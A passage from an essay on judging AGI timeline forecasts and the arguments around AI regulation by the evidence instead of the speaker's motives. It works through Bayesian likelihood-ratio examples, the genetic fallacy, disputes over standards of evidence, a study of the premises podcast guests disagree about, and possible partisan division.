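Opponents of regulation also don't have to argue that AGI is far away. Sacks accepted that superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry, though he said no evidence justified the level of alarm. By August 2026 his main objection to testing models before release was that the delay would let China win. Donald Trump, rejecting a slowdown, said that "whoever wins AI wins". Both arguments are more persuasive if powerful AI is close. An observer therefore can't predict which date a person will favour from their interest in avoiding regulation.

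Readers can also judge Sacks's argument about delay without knowing his motives. He compared the proposed system to the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft, which he said take years. Amodei has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model can help build its successors. How serious the delay would be depends on how often agencies extend such periods and how many models would have to wait.

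### When to discount a speaker

A speaker's stake in a claim matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word for it. Suppose a chief executive has a 95% chance of saying that AGI is coming soon if it is, and an 80% chance of saying so if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of the statement is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. A disinterested speaker might have a 70% chance of saying it if it is true and a 20% chance if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 3.5.

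The table shows what each should do to the opinion of a listener who starts with a 20% probability that AGI is coming soon.

| Speaker | Listener's probability if the speaker says "soon" | If the speaker declines to say it |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 22.9% | 5.9% |
| Disinterested speaker | 46.7% | 8.6% |

A chief executive's prediction that AGI will come soon is very weak evidence, but their refusal to make that prediction is stronger evidence than a disinterested speaker's refusal. Chief executives would rarely pass up the chance to say "soon", so a refusal from one is probably informative. Courts and historians often give extra weight to statements against a speaker's interest for the same reason.

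If five such chief executives reached their views independently, their statements together would give a likelihood ratio of only 2.4, lower than the ratio for one disinterested speaker. Real chief executives read the same results and compete for the same investors, so their agreement is even weaker evidence.

None of this justifies treating a chief executive's claim that AGI is coming soon as evidence that it will come later. That inference assumes that chief executives make the claim more often when it is false than when it is true. This might be the case at a failing company desperate for money, but self-interest alone doesn't imply it.

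A speaker's interest is hard to identify. If calling for a slower pace damages a company's prospects, a call from its leader is strong evidence that the leader is worried. If the call mainly hurts rivals, a leader might make it whether or not they were worried, and the likelihood ratio would again be close to one. A listener who isn't sure which case applies should treat the call as evidence of intermediate strength.

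A speaker's possible bias is less of a reason to doubt an argument than a prediction, because readers can check the argument. If a company publishes a test that others can repeat, readers need to make little allowance for its financial interest. If it says it has secret reasons to expect AGI soon, readers have only its word and should make full allowance for that interest. Many claims fall between these cases. A company may publish accurate results but leave out the tests its model failed, so readers should also ask which results are missing.

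### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. If someone who owns shares in an AI company predicts that AGI is coming soon, it can be sensible to give her testimony little weight. But it is a fallacy to conclude from her shareholding that AGI is not coming soon, because her shares have no effect on when AGI will arrive.

In 2017 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that Silicon Valley's fears of superintelligent AI reflected the ruthless behaviour of its own companies. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replies that the fears did not start in Silicon Valley. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the theory behind them, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before wealthy technology executives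 did.

This reply corrects the history and weakens the suspicion that people in Silicon Valley invented the theory for their own purposes. But even if they had, that would not affect whether the theory is true, and a critic would still have to find a mistake in the argument to refute it.

A reader who can't check every argument may reasonably look harder at one from a person who gains if others believe it. The person's motive is a reason to look for mistakes, but it isn't evidence that the argument contains any.

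### A motive for everyone

Observers can almost always find a motive if they look for one. Critics have accused Amodei of talking up AI to attract money and of talking up its dangers to restrain competitors. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* read Amodei's essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger safeguards, worries that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence.

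Finding a plausible motive is therefore weak evidence of bias. If critics could find one for 95% of biased forecasters and 90% of unbiased ones, finding one would raise the odds of bias by only about 6%. An accusation is more informative if it implies a prediction that could easily be wrong, such as the cartel theory's implication that no company would slow down alone. Some critics respond to a failed prediction by proposing a subtler motive. They may be right, but if their theory can explain both delaying a model and releasing it, neither act is evidence for it.

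A related mistake is to infer a motive from an effect. In Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work", and that governments now focus on speculative future systems. Governments may well be neglecting present harms as a result, but people who sincerely expected superintelligence would tell the same stories and could have the same effect.

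Alberto avoids the problem by assuming that Amodei means what he says and then looking for weaknesses in the plan. Readers can assess these criticisms without knowing whether Amodei is sincere.

### Disagreement about what counts as evidence

Some disputes that look like clashes of motive come from different standards of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued 2026) that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say they don't think the forecasters intend to mislead anyone.

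They object that no validated method produces these numbers. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from past impacts and the laws of physics. Extinction caused by AI has no close precedent and no comparable theory, so they consider an estimate of 10% a guess, even though it looks like a measurement.

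The objection applies less to AGI dates. Forecasters can use decades of data on computing power and several years of data on the tasks AI can complete. But they still have to decide which trend to extend and what level of ability would count as AGI, and they have no past arrival of AGI to check those choices against.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold governments to a higher standard than private forecasters. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Someone could accept this argument and still think AGI by 2030 is quite likely. If they opposed such a law, an enthusiast might wrongly conclude that they are in denial about AI.

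In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) is much more worried about AI than they are but has some sympathy with their position. She compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are informative. Scientific institutions have strict rules about evidence partly because individual scientists have biases and conflicts of interest that are hard to check. The rules make shared conclusions more reliable but slower to reach. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, about 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus formed.

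Suppose two people both start with a 5% probability of AGI by 2030 and see five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the first person counts all five, the combined ratio is 243 and the probability rises to 93%. If the second accepts only evidence with a ratio of at least 20, as a strict scientific standard might require, none of the five qualifies and the probability stays at 5%. Neither cares when AGI arrives, but each may think the other is ignoring the obvious.

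A careful scientist would usually admit that the accepted evidence supports 5%, but that they might bet on a different number. People often miss this distinction in public arguments. "There is no good evidence that AGI is near" can mean that AGI is probably far away, or only that nobody has shown that it is near.

Strict standards are a particular problem when AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Cotra describes a METR experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study newer tools, some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. A sceptic could correctly cite the published experiment, and an enthusiast would be right that it was out of date.

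She still doesn't want governments to abandon scientific standards, because she thinks that would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to sensible AI laws. Her conclusion supports neither side's usual accusation, because scientists can be too slow to recognise a real danger without wanting to deny it.

### What podcast guests disagree about

If values drove the dispute about AI, we might expect opponents to disagree mainly about what is good or bad. In *Why They Disagree* (2025; latest version September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong examined this using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated ones. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

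The researchers then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, even when the speakers had never met, and looked for contradictions between them. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once a deeper one was resolved.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
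| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of AI. LeCun expects powerful AI to arrive gradually and thinks that good AI systems can defend people against bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that self-modifying systems can't be kept safe forever, and that humanity would have no second chance after a failure. More information about today's models would not settle their disagreement, which may be why each side can accuse the other of ignoring the evidence.

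The results make it less likely that the two sides simply want different futures, but they don't rule out motivated reasoning. On Kunda's account, a preference could lead someone to adopt a convenient belief about causes. "AI will improve gradually" sounds neutral even if the speaker finds it comforting. Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do.

The sample is also limited, because podcast guests who discuss AI are not typical experts, and a host interested in technology may draw out technical reasons more than moral ones. The analysis is about risk rather than AGI dates, but one of the main disagreements, over whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, is closely related to timelines.

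### Political parties

Many of the accusations against Anthropic in late 2026 came from conservative commentators. Wilcox described effective altruism as left-wing and criticised Anthropic for hiring officials from the Biden administration. Partisan attacks like these could turn opinions about AGI into signs of political loyalty, as has happened with climate change.

No poll from 2026 seems to have compared when Republicans and Democrats expect AGI, so it is unclear whether the public's timelines differ by party. Polls about regulation would not be a good substitute, since a Republican who expects AGI in 2029 may oppose new rules because of competition with China, while a Democrat who expects it in 2050 may support them because of concern about jobs. In the nanotechnology experiment, people's views differed more clearly by cultural outlook than by party, so party may not be the main division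 over AGI either.

Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes that are now about forecasts and causes could harden into conflicts of identity. To detect this, pollsters would need to ask people each year when they expect AGI, using the same definition and before mentioning any politician or company. If Republicans and Democrats gave similar dates at first but later diverged while reading about the same new models, party loyalty would be one possible cause. Pollsters could test this by telling a random half of participants which party's leaders had recently predicted an early date.
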